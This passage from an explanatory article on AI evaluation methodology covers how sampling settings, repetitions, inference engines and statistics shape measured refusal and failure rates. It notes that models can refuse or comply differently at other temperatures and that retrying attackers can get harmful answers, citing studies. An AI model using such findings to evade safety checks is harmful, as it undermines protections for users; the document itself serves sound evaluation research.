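An evaluator who controls the host can make a run repeat exactly, which helps find software bugs and lets others check the transcripts. At a temperature above zero, a repeatable run still has the random error of a single draw.

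At temperature zero on a batch-invariant host, nothing is random, so each prompt always gets the same output. But that output can depend on how the setup rounds its sums. Suppose that, given a harmful prompt, a model assigns almost equal probability to a first token that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. The model might refuse 1,000 times out of 1,000 on one host and answer every time on another that uses a different GPU. Repeating the prompt on either host would not show how close the model was to doing the opposite.

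## How do temperature and other sampling settings change a failure rate?

Suppose that a model's reply to a harmful prompt depends on its first token, which begins either a refusal or a compliant answer, and that the refusal token leads by two logits. The softmax formula then reduces to

q = 1 / (1 + e^(2/T))

where q is the probability of compliance and T is the temperature. The table gives q for this prompt and for its mirror image, where the compliant token leads by two.

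| Temperature | Refusal leads by two logits | Compliance leads by two logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 95% |
| 1 | 12% | 88% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% |

An evaluator who tests the first prompt with greedy decoding will see a refusal. New seeds won't change that, and the rounding errors that cause most flips at temperature zero are too small to overcome a lead of two logits. The measured failure rate will be zero every time, but a product that runs the same model at temperature 1 would comply about one time in eight. Repeating the greedy run can't reveal this, because the difference between the two temperatures is systematic.

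A higher temperature can raise or lower the failure rate. If refusal is the most likely reply on nine prompts out of ten and compliance on the tenth, going from greedy decoding to temperature 1 can raise the failure rate from 10% to about 20%. If the proportions are reversed, the rate can fall from 90% to about 80%. The size of the effect has to be measured, because a real model can word a refusal in many ways and can switch between refusing and complying after the first token.

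### Larsen's comparison of four temperatures

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how consistently four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. Larsen sent each model 876 requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 outputs. For the comparison between models, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each output to be a refusal, partial compliance (a hedged answer with warnings) or compliance.

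Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a prompt's outputs that have its most common label. One request for copyrighted content got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. The index measures consistency, not safety, so a prompt that always gets a harmful answer scores a perfect 1. Gemma 3 12B had the highest average index of the four models, 0.965, and the lowest refusal rate, 78.5%.

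The next table gives the flip rate, the share of prompts whose label changed at least once. Each of the first four columns of figures covers five outputs per prompt at one temperature, and the last covers all 20.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
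| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The average over the four models rose from 7.8% at temperature zero to 19.4% at temperature 1. Much of the instability came from copyright-related requests. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if its index was below 0.8. Of the 112 copyright-related requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that this reflects the models' uncertainty about whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful at all. A prompt set without such requests would probably have had a much lower flip rate.

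Temperature had a statistically significant but small effect on stability. The average stability index fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. Kendall's W, which measures how consistently the temperatures rank in the same order across prompts, was 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. With about 3,500 pairs of prompt and model, even an effect this small is easily significant. Most of the prompts are blunt requests that the models refuse almost every time, whatever the temperature.

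Some of the flips came from the judge. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 produced identical text all five times at temperature zero, but the judge still gave mixed labels on nine of them, which are among the model's 81 flips at that temperature. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, its noise alone would have been enough to flip about 50. On Llama 3.1, the judge gave mixed labels for only one of 643 such prompts. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably added to the noise.

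A flip rate also rises with the number of outputs. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% chance of flipping in a set of five outputs, and a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance in a set of twenty. This is partly why the last column of the table has the highest figures. That column also pools four temperatures, so it mixes random error with systematic differences. Two flip rates are comparable only if they come from the same number of outputs.

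The flip rate and the failure rate can move in opposite directions. Larsen found the lowest compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1, where labels were least stable. The paper's other figures imply an average of about 6% across all four temperatures, so this would be a steep fall. Flatter odds probably don't fully explain it, because in the two-token example, a prompt that favors compliance still gets a compliant answer more than half the time at any temperature. Larsen suggests that the outputs at temperature 1 were less coherent and so didn't engage with the request. That is plausible because Larsen had switched off top-p and top-k, which left even very unlikely tokens available, but Larsen didn't test it.

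### When text breaks down, and when refusals do

High temperatures can distort a failure rate by making a model's text incoherent. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, with top-p at 0.9. The rate of unsafe answers stayed between 3.0% and 3.9% from temperature 0 to 1, rose to 8.3% at 1.3, and then fell to 5.7% at 1.6. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the share that the model fulfilled dropped to zero at 1.6. The paper attributes that zero to degenerate output rather than safer behavior, a difference an evaluator could easily miss by looking only at the score.

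Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, kept the text coherent at high temperatures by removing unlikely tokens before each draw. They tested seven open-weight models on 2,650 prompts. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they generated ten outputs from that model at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of these outputs were still refusals. Across ten outputs, though, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent non-refusal.

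Not all of these lost refusals are safety failures. A model should answer about half of the 2,650 prompts, so some of the refusals under greedy decoding were already mistakes. Garbled outputs also counted as lost refusals in the 91.9% figure.

The same study shows how a refusal can survive a change in its first few tokens. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench collection, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of the outputs for refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening. Even so, 93.4% of the outputs were refusals. The model often still refused after a different opening, so its refusals were more robust than the two-token example would suggest.

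Howard and colleagues also built a decoder that makes refusals depend less on temperature. It starts each reply greedily and returns the greedy reply if it is a refusal. Otherwise, it discards that reply and samples a new one at the high temperature. This raised the share of refusals preserved at temperature 2 to 98.3%. For a product with such a decoder, greedy test results would be a much better guide to refusals at high temperatures.

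The effect of temperature also differs between model families. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures 0 and 0.7 on fine-tuned models. The higher temperature always raised the average harmfulness score of the Llama-based models, but had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones. An evaluator therefore can't use a standard correction to estimate the failure rate at another temperature from the rate at temperature 0.

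### Temperature and ability

In the coding experiment on SWE-Bench-Verified, temperature made a much larger difference for one model, DeepSWE-preview. Bjarnason and colleagues found that in nano-agent it solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. In R2E-Gym it solved 34.4% and 19.2%. Each figure is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.5 points, so chance can't explain gaps this large. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration improves this model's problem-solving.

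Devstral-2 showed no such effect, solving 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at zero. But the experiment changed its temperature much less than DeepSWE-preview's.

Evaluators often set the temperature to zero to get repeatable results. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, this would have understated the model's ability by about a third, and repeating the test ten times would not have revealed the error. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same error would make a model look safer than it is.

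Evaluators often use the software's default temperature rather than choosing one. Epoch AI compared four packages whose defaults would give three different failure rates for the prompt on which refusal leads by two logits. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness defaults to temperature 0 for models accessed through an API, which would give 0%. OpenAI's simple-evals and Groq's openbench default to 0.5, which would give 2%. The scripts for OpenAI's gpt-oss models default to 1.0, which would give 12%.

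Epoch AI's test with gpt-oss doesn't show how much these defaults matter. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with 198 questions, a score in that range has a standard error of about three points, so the spread is compatible with no effect or with an effect of a few points.

### Top-p and recommended settings

Top-p can turn a small failure probability into zero. Suppose top-p is set to 0.9. At temperature 0.7, the refusal token in the two-token example has a probability of about 95%. This exceeds the 0.9 threshold, so the host drops the other token and the model always refuses. At temperature 1, the refusal token has a probability of 88%, which is below the threshold, so both tokens stay and the model complies 12% of the time.

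Developers recommend different settings for their models, and safety studies often follow them. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ran every model at its default settings, and *Mood Matters* (2026) used each model family's recommended settings where they existed. This table applies some of those settings to the prompt on which refusal leads by two logits, assuming the host applies temperature before top-p.

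| Settings for | Temperature | Top-p | Compliance without top-p | Compliance with top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 0.6 | 0.95 | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 0.7 | 0.95 | 5% | 5% |
| Apertus | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8% | 0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct | 1.1 | 0.95 | 14% | 14% |

If five models had identical logits on this prompt, differences in their sampling settings would still make two of them comply sometimes and the other three never. The comparison is useful for learning how the models behave at their developers' recommended settings, but the settings are a confound for anyone asking whether one model's training made it safer than another's.

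The problem is worse when a study uses recommended settings for some models and greedy decoding for others. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) followed the official recommendations for open models, but requested temperature zero for closed models without recommended settings. It kept each model's settings the same across test conditions, so a change in settings can't explain a model's different results between conditions. But a difference in failure rate between an open model and a closed one could still come partly from temperature.

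On real prompts, the probability of refusing is spread over several opening tokens, so top-p rarely makes such a clean cut. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) varied temperature, top-p and top-k for two models with extra safety training. Higher values of all three tended to increase the share of successful attacks, and temperature had the largest effect. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that try to get around safety training, the share rose markedly for both models above a temperature of 0.8. Safety also declined at extremely high values of top-p and top-k.

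### Length limits and reasoning effort

Evaluators also limit how many tokens a model may generate. Howard and colleagues allowed 128 tokens, *Mood Matters* 300 and Larsen 512, while *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* allowed 8,192. A short limit can lower the failure rate, as with the truncated drug answer. It can also raise the rate, because some replies seem to comply at first and refuse later, and the judge may never see the refusal. More repetitions would not correct either error, since every output has the same limit.

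With reasoning models, a token limit can also hide failures by ending a reply before the answer begins. On Claude Fable 5.2, thinking tokens count towards the limit, and Anthropic warns that requests that worked on Fable 5.1 can be cut off this way. Fable 5.1 usually followed an instruction to answer without deliberating, but in Anthropic's tests the instruction didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above. An evaluator who reused an old script with a small limit could therefore get more empty replies from Fable 5.2. If the judge labeled them safe, the newer model would appear to have a lower failure rate. The interface reports when a reply has hit the limit, so the evaluator can count these cases separately.

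Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers, is also part of the configuration. Anthropic's default is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2. If an evaluator leaves the setting out of the request, the two models run at different levels without any error message. Anthropic advises customers who switch models to set the effort explicitly and repeat their own evaluations at several levels.

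A setting can also fail to reach the model. When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss 120B through OpenRouter, one provider, Amazon Bedrock, didn't receive the correct effort setting, and the model performed the same there at all three effort levels. An evaluator with results only from Bedrock could have concluded that effort makes no difference on that test.

### Models that no longer accept a temperature

An evaluator can run an open-weight model at any temperature, but several leading closed models no longer allow this. Some Claude models reject or ignore the setting, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers should remove temperature and top-p from requests unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that level, so their users can't set a temperature at all. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but an evaluator can vary their temperature only by testing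 them without reasoning. The evaluator would then be testing a different configuration from the one most customers use, at least on Terra, where the default effort is medium.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k but ignore all three settings, according to software developer Vincent Schmalbach's summary of Google's migration guide.

Fixed settings remove one confound, since two evaluators of the same model can no longer choose different temperatures. They also prevent anyone outside the company from measuring how the failure rate changes with temperature, or from repeating an older model's greedy-decoding test on its successor.

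An old script may keep running after such a change. In October 2026, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google, 2026). An evaluator who requests the older model at temperature zero now gets a reply from the newer one, which ignores the temperature setting.

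## How many repetitions are needed, and what does a run without failures show?

After choosing sampling settings, evaluators have to decide how many outputs to generate for each prompt. In Miller's formula, generating more outputs reduces the term for chance variation within a prompt, E[σ²], but not the term for differences between prompts, Var(x).

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on a test with 200 prompts. If the failures are evenly spread, the model fails on each prompt 10% of the time. Var(x) is then zero because the prompts don't differ, and E[σ²] is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the model instead always fails on 20 prompts and never on the other 180, E[σ²] is zero because nothing varies within a prompt, and Var(x) is 0.09. With one output per prompt, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate) is √(0.09/200), or 2.1 percentage points, in both cases.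 With ten outputs per prompt, it falls to √(0.009/200), or 0.7 points, if the failures are evenly spread, but stays at 2.1 points if they are concentrated.

| Percentage points | Evenly spread failures | Concentrated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, one output per prompt | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Standard error, ten outputs per prompt | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Standard deviation between single runs on the same 200 prompts | 2.1 | 0 |

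The standard errors in the table apply to an estimate for similar prompts outside the test. When the failures are concentrated, an estimate for these 200 prompts alone has no random error.

Most tests lie between these extremes. In Miller's example, where repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance, two outputs per prompt remove a third, four remove half and six remove five ninths. If new prompts are no harder to obtain than repeat outputs, adding prompts is always better. With B outputs in total and K per prompt, the variance is (K · Var(x) + E[σ²]) / B, which is lowest when K is 1. Repetition is useful when good prompts are scarce, or when the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves on individual prompts.

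A small pilot with a few outputs per prompt can show how large each part is. Wang recommends measuring the variance among each prompt's outputs and averaging it over the prompts. This is much more precise than comparing the total scores of a few runs. In Wang's simulation of 100 coin-toss questions with five runs, the estimate based on totals had about 500 times the variance. The averaging method requires independent random draws for each question, so a shared schedule of seeds, like the one in Liu's negotiation test, may make it invalid.

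Lowering the temperature can move variance from within prompts to between them, where repetition can't reduce it. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, the variance between questions, Var(x), is 1/12 at temperature 1. Greedy decoding raises it to 1/4, because the model always succeeds on questions where its probability of success was above one half and always fails on the rest. Wang found this pattern in comparisons of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from differences between questions at temperature 0.2 and from chance variation at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

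Some tests need no repetition. If the answer is a single token and the host returns token probabilities, Miller advises using the probability of the correct token as the score.

### Why the spread between runs is not a confidence interval

If 20 of 200 prompts always fail and the rest always pass, every run on those prompts gives a 10% failure rate, whatever the seed. An evaluator who used the spread between runs as an error bar would therefore report an error of zero. But another 200 prompts from the same source could easily include 16 or 24 that always fail, for a failure rate of 8% or 12%.

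Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) measured both the variation between seeds and the uncertainty from the choice of test items in *VANTAGE-Bench*, which tests how well models interpret footage from sources such as traffic and warehouse cameras. One task, with 163 items, asks whether an event such as a collision took place. With greedy decoding, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on this task had a standard deviation of 0.31 points across three seeds. Resampling the items gave a 95% confidence interval of 59.4 ± 7.6 points. Bhat and colleagues warn readers not to treat the seed figures as a confidence interval or use them to judge whether two models differ.

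Wang makes the same criticism of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on fewer than 100 command-line tasks. Its developers based their confidence intervals on variation between runs. Such an interval is correct for someone who cares only about the tasks in the test, as with a driving theory exam whose questions are public.

### Prompts that belong together

Resampling the prompts can also understate the error if some of them are related. Many tests ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all its questions wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller adds a term for this:

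SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group (cluster). If scores within a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the clustered error was almost twice the ordinary one, and on RACE-H, another reading test, it was 10% larger.

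Several outputs from one prompt also form a cluster. In the example with concentrated failures, ten outputs for each of 200 prompts make 2,000 outputs. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 points, but the correct figure is 2.1. Averaging each prompt's outputs and calculating the standard error from the 200 averages corrects this.

These corrections are standard in other sciences, but *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for ICLR 2026, describes their adoption in AI as uneven. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

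### How many runs it takes to detect a difference

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a comparison of two agents needs on a fixed set of tasks. Let σ be the standard deviation between single-run scores. If each agent has n runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% significance level, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference, Δ, were exactly that large, chance would push the measured one below the threshold half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, Δ has to be a further 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

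n ≥ 2 (2.80 σ / Δ)²

With a standard deviation (σ) of 1.5 points, the median in their experiment, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs per agent (8.8 before rounding up). Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, so detecting a one-point difference takes 36. The number also depends heavily on the standard deviation. Detecting a one-point difference would take eight runs per agent at the smallest standard deviation they observed, 0.7 points, and 51 at the largest, 1.8 points.

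The formula does not account for the choice of tasks. After nine runs each, a two-point lead on SWE-Bench-Verified is good evidence that one agent is better on those 500 tasks, but weaker evidence that it is better on other software problems. For a comparison with one output per task, Wang estimates the standard error of the difference between two models as about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the score and N the number of tasks. This rule of thumb fits many tests, including SWE-Bench-Verified. With a score of 34% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.1 points, so a lead must exceed about four points to be significant.

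A paired comparison can detect smaller differences. Instead of comparing two overall averages, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each prompt and calculates the standard error of those differences:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when both models tend to fail on the same prompts. If both always fail on the same 20 of 200 prompts, the difference between them is zero on every prompt, and the choice of prompts adds no error to the comparison. Pairing requires per-prompt results, which many published reports omit.

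Wang shows how pairing and repetition work together on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. When scores are around 50% and each model produces one output per problem, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many outputs lowers this to eight points, and doing both lowers it to between two and four. Pairing removes much of the error from the choice of problems, and averaging removes the error from sampling.

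Miller's planning formula includes both sources of error:

n = 2.80² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

n is the number of questions, δ is the smallest difference to detect, and ω² is the variance of the difference between the models' question means. For each model, σ² is the average variance within a question and K is the number of outputs per question. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, increasing the outputs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. More outputs can't lower it much further. Even with no variation within questions, detecting a three-point difference would take about 969 questions.

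### Larsen's advice on samples per prompt

Larsen recommends far fewer repetitions, but for a different goal, which is to give each prompt its correct label. Larsen pooled the 20 outputs that Llama 3.1 8B produced for each prompt and treated the most common label as correct. The label of a single output matched it 92.5% of the time, the majority label of three outputs 95.1%, and that of ten outputs 97.8%.

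The next table gives the agreement at each temperature separately, where the reference is the most common label among five outputs.

| Temperature | One output | Majority of three outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen therefore advises one output with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher temperatures and ten when pooling temperatures. These numbers are somewhat optimistic because the smaller samples come from the same outputs whose majority answer serves as the reference. A sample of all five outputs would always match the reference, even if five new outputs would give a different majority.

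A majority label is also a poor measure of safety because it hides less frequent failures. If a model refuses a request four times out of five, the majority label is a refusal, and a larger sample only makes that label more certain. To estimate the failure rate, the evaluator should average the labels. The high agreement at temperature 0 doesn't show how often the model fails at other temperatures.

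### A run without failures

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes 299 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The same formula gives an upper limit for the failure rate after a run with no failures. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

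(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 3%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 failures in a million similar requests.

With several outputs per prompt, the right value of n depends on the claim. Suppose 200 prompts with ten outputs each produce no failures. For the average failure rate on these 200 prompts, all 2,000 outputs count, and the upper limit is 0.15%. For similar prompts outside the test, the safe choice is to count only the 200 prompts, which gives 1.5%, because some untested prompts might always fail and repeating the tested prompts can't reveal them. Any single prompt has only ten trials, so the exact formula gives an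 upper limit of 26% for its failure rate.

The rule assumes that the judge would recognise a failure. It also applies only to the configuration tested, since repeating a prompt on one host can't reveal a failure that occurs only on another.

### Failing once, on average or every time

Some users need an agent to succeed once, while others need it to succeed every time. For a prompt with success probability s and k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success, pass@k, is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. The chance that all k attempts succeed, pass^k, is sᵏ. Evaluators don't know s, so they estimate both from m attempts, c of which succeeded:

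pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The evaluator calculates each value for every prompt and averages across prompts. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary average score.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated these measures from ten runs of each agent. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved 63.5% on average, 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time. If all tasks had been equally hard for DeepSWE-preview, it would have solved about 88% at least once and 0.5% every time. Its measured range is much narrower, which shows that much of the variation comes from differences between tasks.

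In a safety test, where a success is a refusal, 1 − pass^k is the share of prompts on which an attacker gets a harmful answer at least once in k attempts. If every prompt fails 10% of the time, ten attempts produce at least one harmful answer on 65% of prompts. If 20 of the 200 prompts always fail and the rest never do, the share stays at 10%. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but an attacker who can retry succeeds on many more prompts when the failures are spread evenly.

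Larsen estimated how many attempts such an attacker would need. The median was two attempts among 454 combinations of model and prompt with at least one fully compliant answer. This median excludes the large majority of combinations, which never produced a compliant answer in 20 outputs, so it doesn't apply to harmful requests in general.

High average scores can also hide unreliability on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 136 families of four similar prompts that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture. With six outputs generated per prompt, the five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They averaged 86% when passing a family required being right on four attempts at each of its four prompts, 16 in all.

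| Model | Single attempt | Four attempts at one prompt | All 16 attempts at a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Repeating a prompt four times lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score by only 0.3 points, so nearly all its failures were on prompts that it always failed. Most of the further drop came from the similar prompts. A model that failed one prompt in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, so a perfect record on one wording is weak evidence about how it will do on another. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on families came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and half from prompts with mixed results.

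The absolute scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development. Refusals also count as failures. If they did not, Claude Opus 5.5 would have passed 67.4% of the families.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Under the rule of three, setting an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate takes three million trials without a failure. Several recent methods try to get more information from fewer outputs.

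Repetitions can be concentrated on the prompts most likely to hide a failure. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts with a few outputs per prompt, then uses those results and similarities between prompts to rank the prompts that have not yet produced a failure. The highest-ranked prompts get the remaining repetitions. This helps find failures, but a plain average over all outputs would overstate the failure rate because riskier prompts would have more outputs.

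In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the failure probability of a single prompt. They generate answers from an unsafe model, which produces harmful text much more often, and weight each harmful answer by how probable it is under the tested model. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times less probable under the tested model than under the unsafe one counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would have a 5% chance of including even one such failure. The method needs the probabilities that the tested model assigns to whole answers, which many commercial interfaces don't supply. It can also miss kinds of harmful answer that the unsafe model rarely writes.

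In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the failure probability of the riskiest prompt in a set much larger than the one they tested. They estimate each test prompt's failure probability, p, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it to the larger set.

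Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically fails 0.1% of the time and the riskiest in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. If p is the probability of failure, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 would fail about 5% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%. An evaluator who can measure small probabilities can therefore find signs of likely failures at larger scale, even from a small test with no observed failures.

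To check the method, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prompts asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 full answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that suggested a harmful answer. The method correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 50% three times out of four.

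The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, but a popular model answers billions. They also depend on ten prompts, so another test set could give a different forecast. Most importantly, the method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The risk score was the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models tested, the forecast was lower than the highest score that later appeared. The paper explains that forecasts tend to be too low when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks.

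*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimated probabilities differed substantially between models and between sets of prompts, so an evaluator can't apply an estimate from one prompt source to another.

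## Does the software that runs the model change the result?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines has to choose an inference engine. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found about 120 engines and measured how much the choice of engine affects benchmark scores. They compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, using Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference.

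They ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks: GSM8K (1,319 mathematics word problems), GPQA-Diamond, SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). They kept the weights, 16-bit number format, prompts and GPU the same across engines and used greedy decoding. Each engine handled one request at a time, so other requests in a batch couldn't affect the rounding. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that each of three models solved.

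| Engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47 | 84.23 | 90.83 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 84.15 | 90.45 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 84.53 | 90.45 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 74.30 | 90.75 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 84.23 | 90.45 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 83.85 | 90.47 |

DeepSeek's 16.6-point gap between transformers and Ollama was the largest in this main comparison. Across the 20 model-benchmark pairs, the median gap between the best and worst engine was 3.3 points, and in seven pairs the gap was one point or less.

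Individual answers changed more than the scores did. DeepSeek's final answer on Ollama differed from the reference on 361 of the GSM8K problems (27.37%), but the 16.6-point drop in its score accounts for only 219 of them. The other 142 either changed from one wrong answer to another or cancelled out, with as many answers becoming right as wrong.

The engine rarely changed the ranking of the models. Of the 20 rankings of the five models, one for each engine and benchmark, 19 match the order on transformers. The exception is GPQA-Diamond on LMDeploy, where DeepSeek finished one question ahead of Qwen3 4B. These five models differ widely in ability, though, and models closer in ability would change places more easily. Comparing scores from different engines is riskier. Llama beats DeepSeek by 5.5 points on GSM8K if both run on vLLM, but loses by 4.0 points if Llama runs on Ollama and DeepSeek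 on vLLM.

### The same score twelve times

Pape and colleagues ran every configuration with twelve seeds. For DeepSeek and Llama, the standard deviation on GSM8K was zero on every engine. DeepSeek, for example, scored 61.87% on Ollama with all twelve seeds.

Greedy decoding ignores the seed, and with one request at a time on the same GPU, each engine made the same rounding errors in every run. Each engine therefore repeated its own results exactly, even though engines prepare the prompt or do the arithmetic differently.

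An error bar based on the twelve runs would have zero width, although five other ways of running the same weights give scores 12 to 17 points higher. The 61.87% is the model's exact score on these problems under one configuration, but it's a poor guide to the score under the others, and running more seeds wouldn't make it a better one.

Greedy decoding doesn't cause the gap between engines. When Pape and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7, the scores varied more from seed to seed, but the gaps between engines stayed nearly the same. Greedy decoding can make some reasoning models repeat themselves, including DeepSeek, so the absolute scores may understate what DeepSeek can do.

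Some configurations' scores did vary between seeds. Qwen3 Thinking 30B's score on GPQA-Diamond had a standard deviation of 2.56 points on vLLM, not much less than the 3.45-point gap between its best and worst engines. Scores on SimpleQA Verified varied slightly on every engine, probably because a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers.

### Hidden defaults

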